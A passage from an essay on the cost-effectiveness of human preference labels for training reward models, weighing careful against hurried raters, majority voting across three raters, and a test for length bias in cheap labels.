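| $25 an hour, still guessing on 30% | $2.71 | 3,692 | 1,809 |

The better-paid raters are better value, but only if they are careful. The vendor could spend a tenth of their time on repeated items to check this and still get 2,700 new careful labels. If the alternative is a $2 label at an η of 0.7, a careful label is worth up to $4.08, which pays for 8 minutes at about $30 an hour. At an η of 0.9, it is worth only $2.47, or $18.50 an hour. If careful work took 20 minutes per label, as comparing two legal memos might, $10,000 would buy only 1,200 careful labels at $25 an hour, and the $2 labels would be better value.

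Stiennon and colleagues' results also favour more labels over more accurate ones in some cases. Taking the majority of three raters' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By the same rule, that gives about 1.5 times as much information per pair for three times the price, and OpenAI usually bought one label per pair. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others didn't improve the reward model, so their labels were apparently still useful.

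All of this assumes that hurried raters guess at random. If they share a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, buying more labels won't help, but a developer that prefers cheap labels can test for one. For $1,000, it could pay careful raters $25 an hour to judge 300 of the pairs again. If the careful raters favoured the longer response half the time and the cheap labels favoured it 59% of the time, the nine-point gap would usually be too large to put down to chance.
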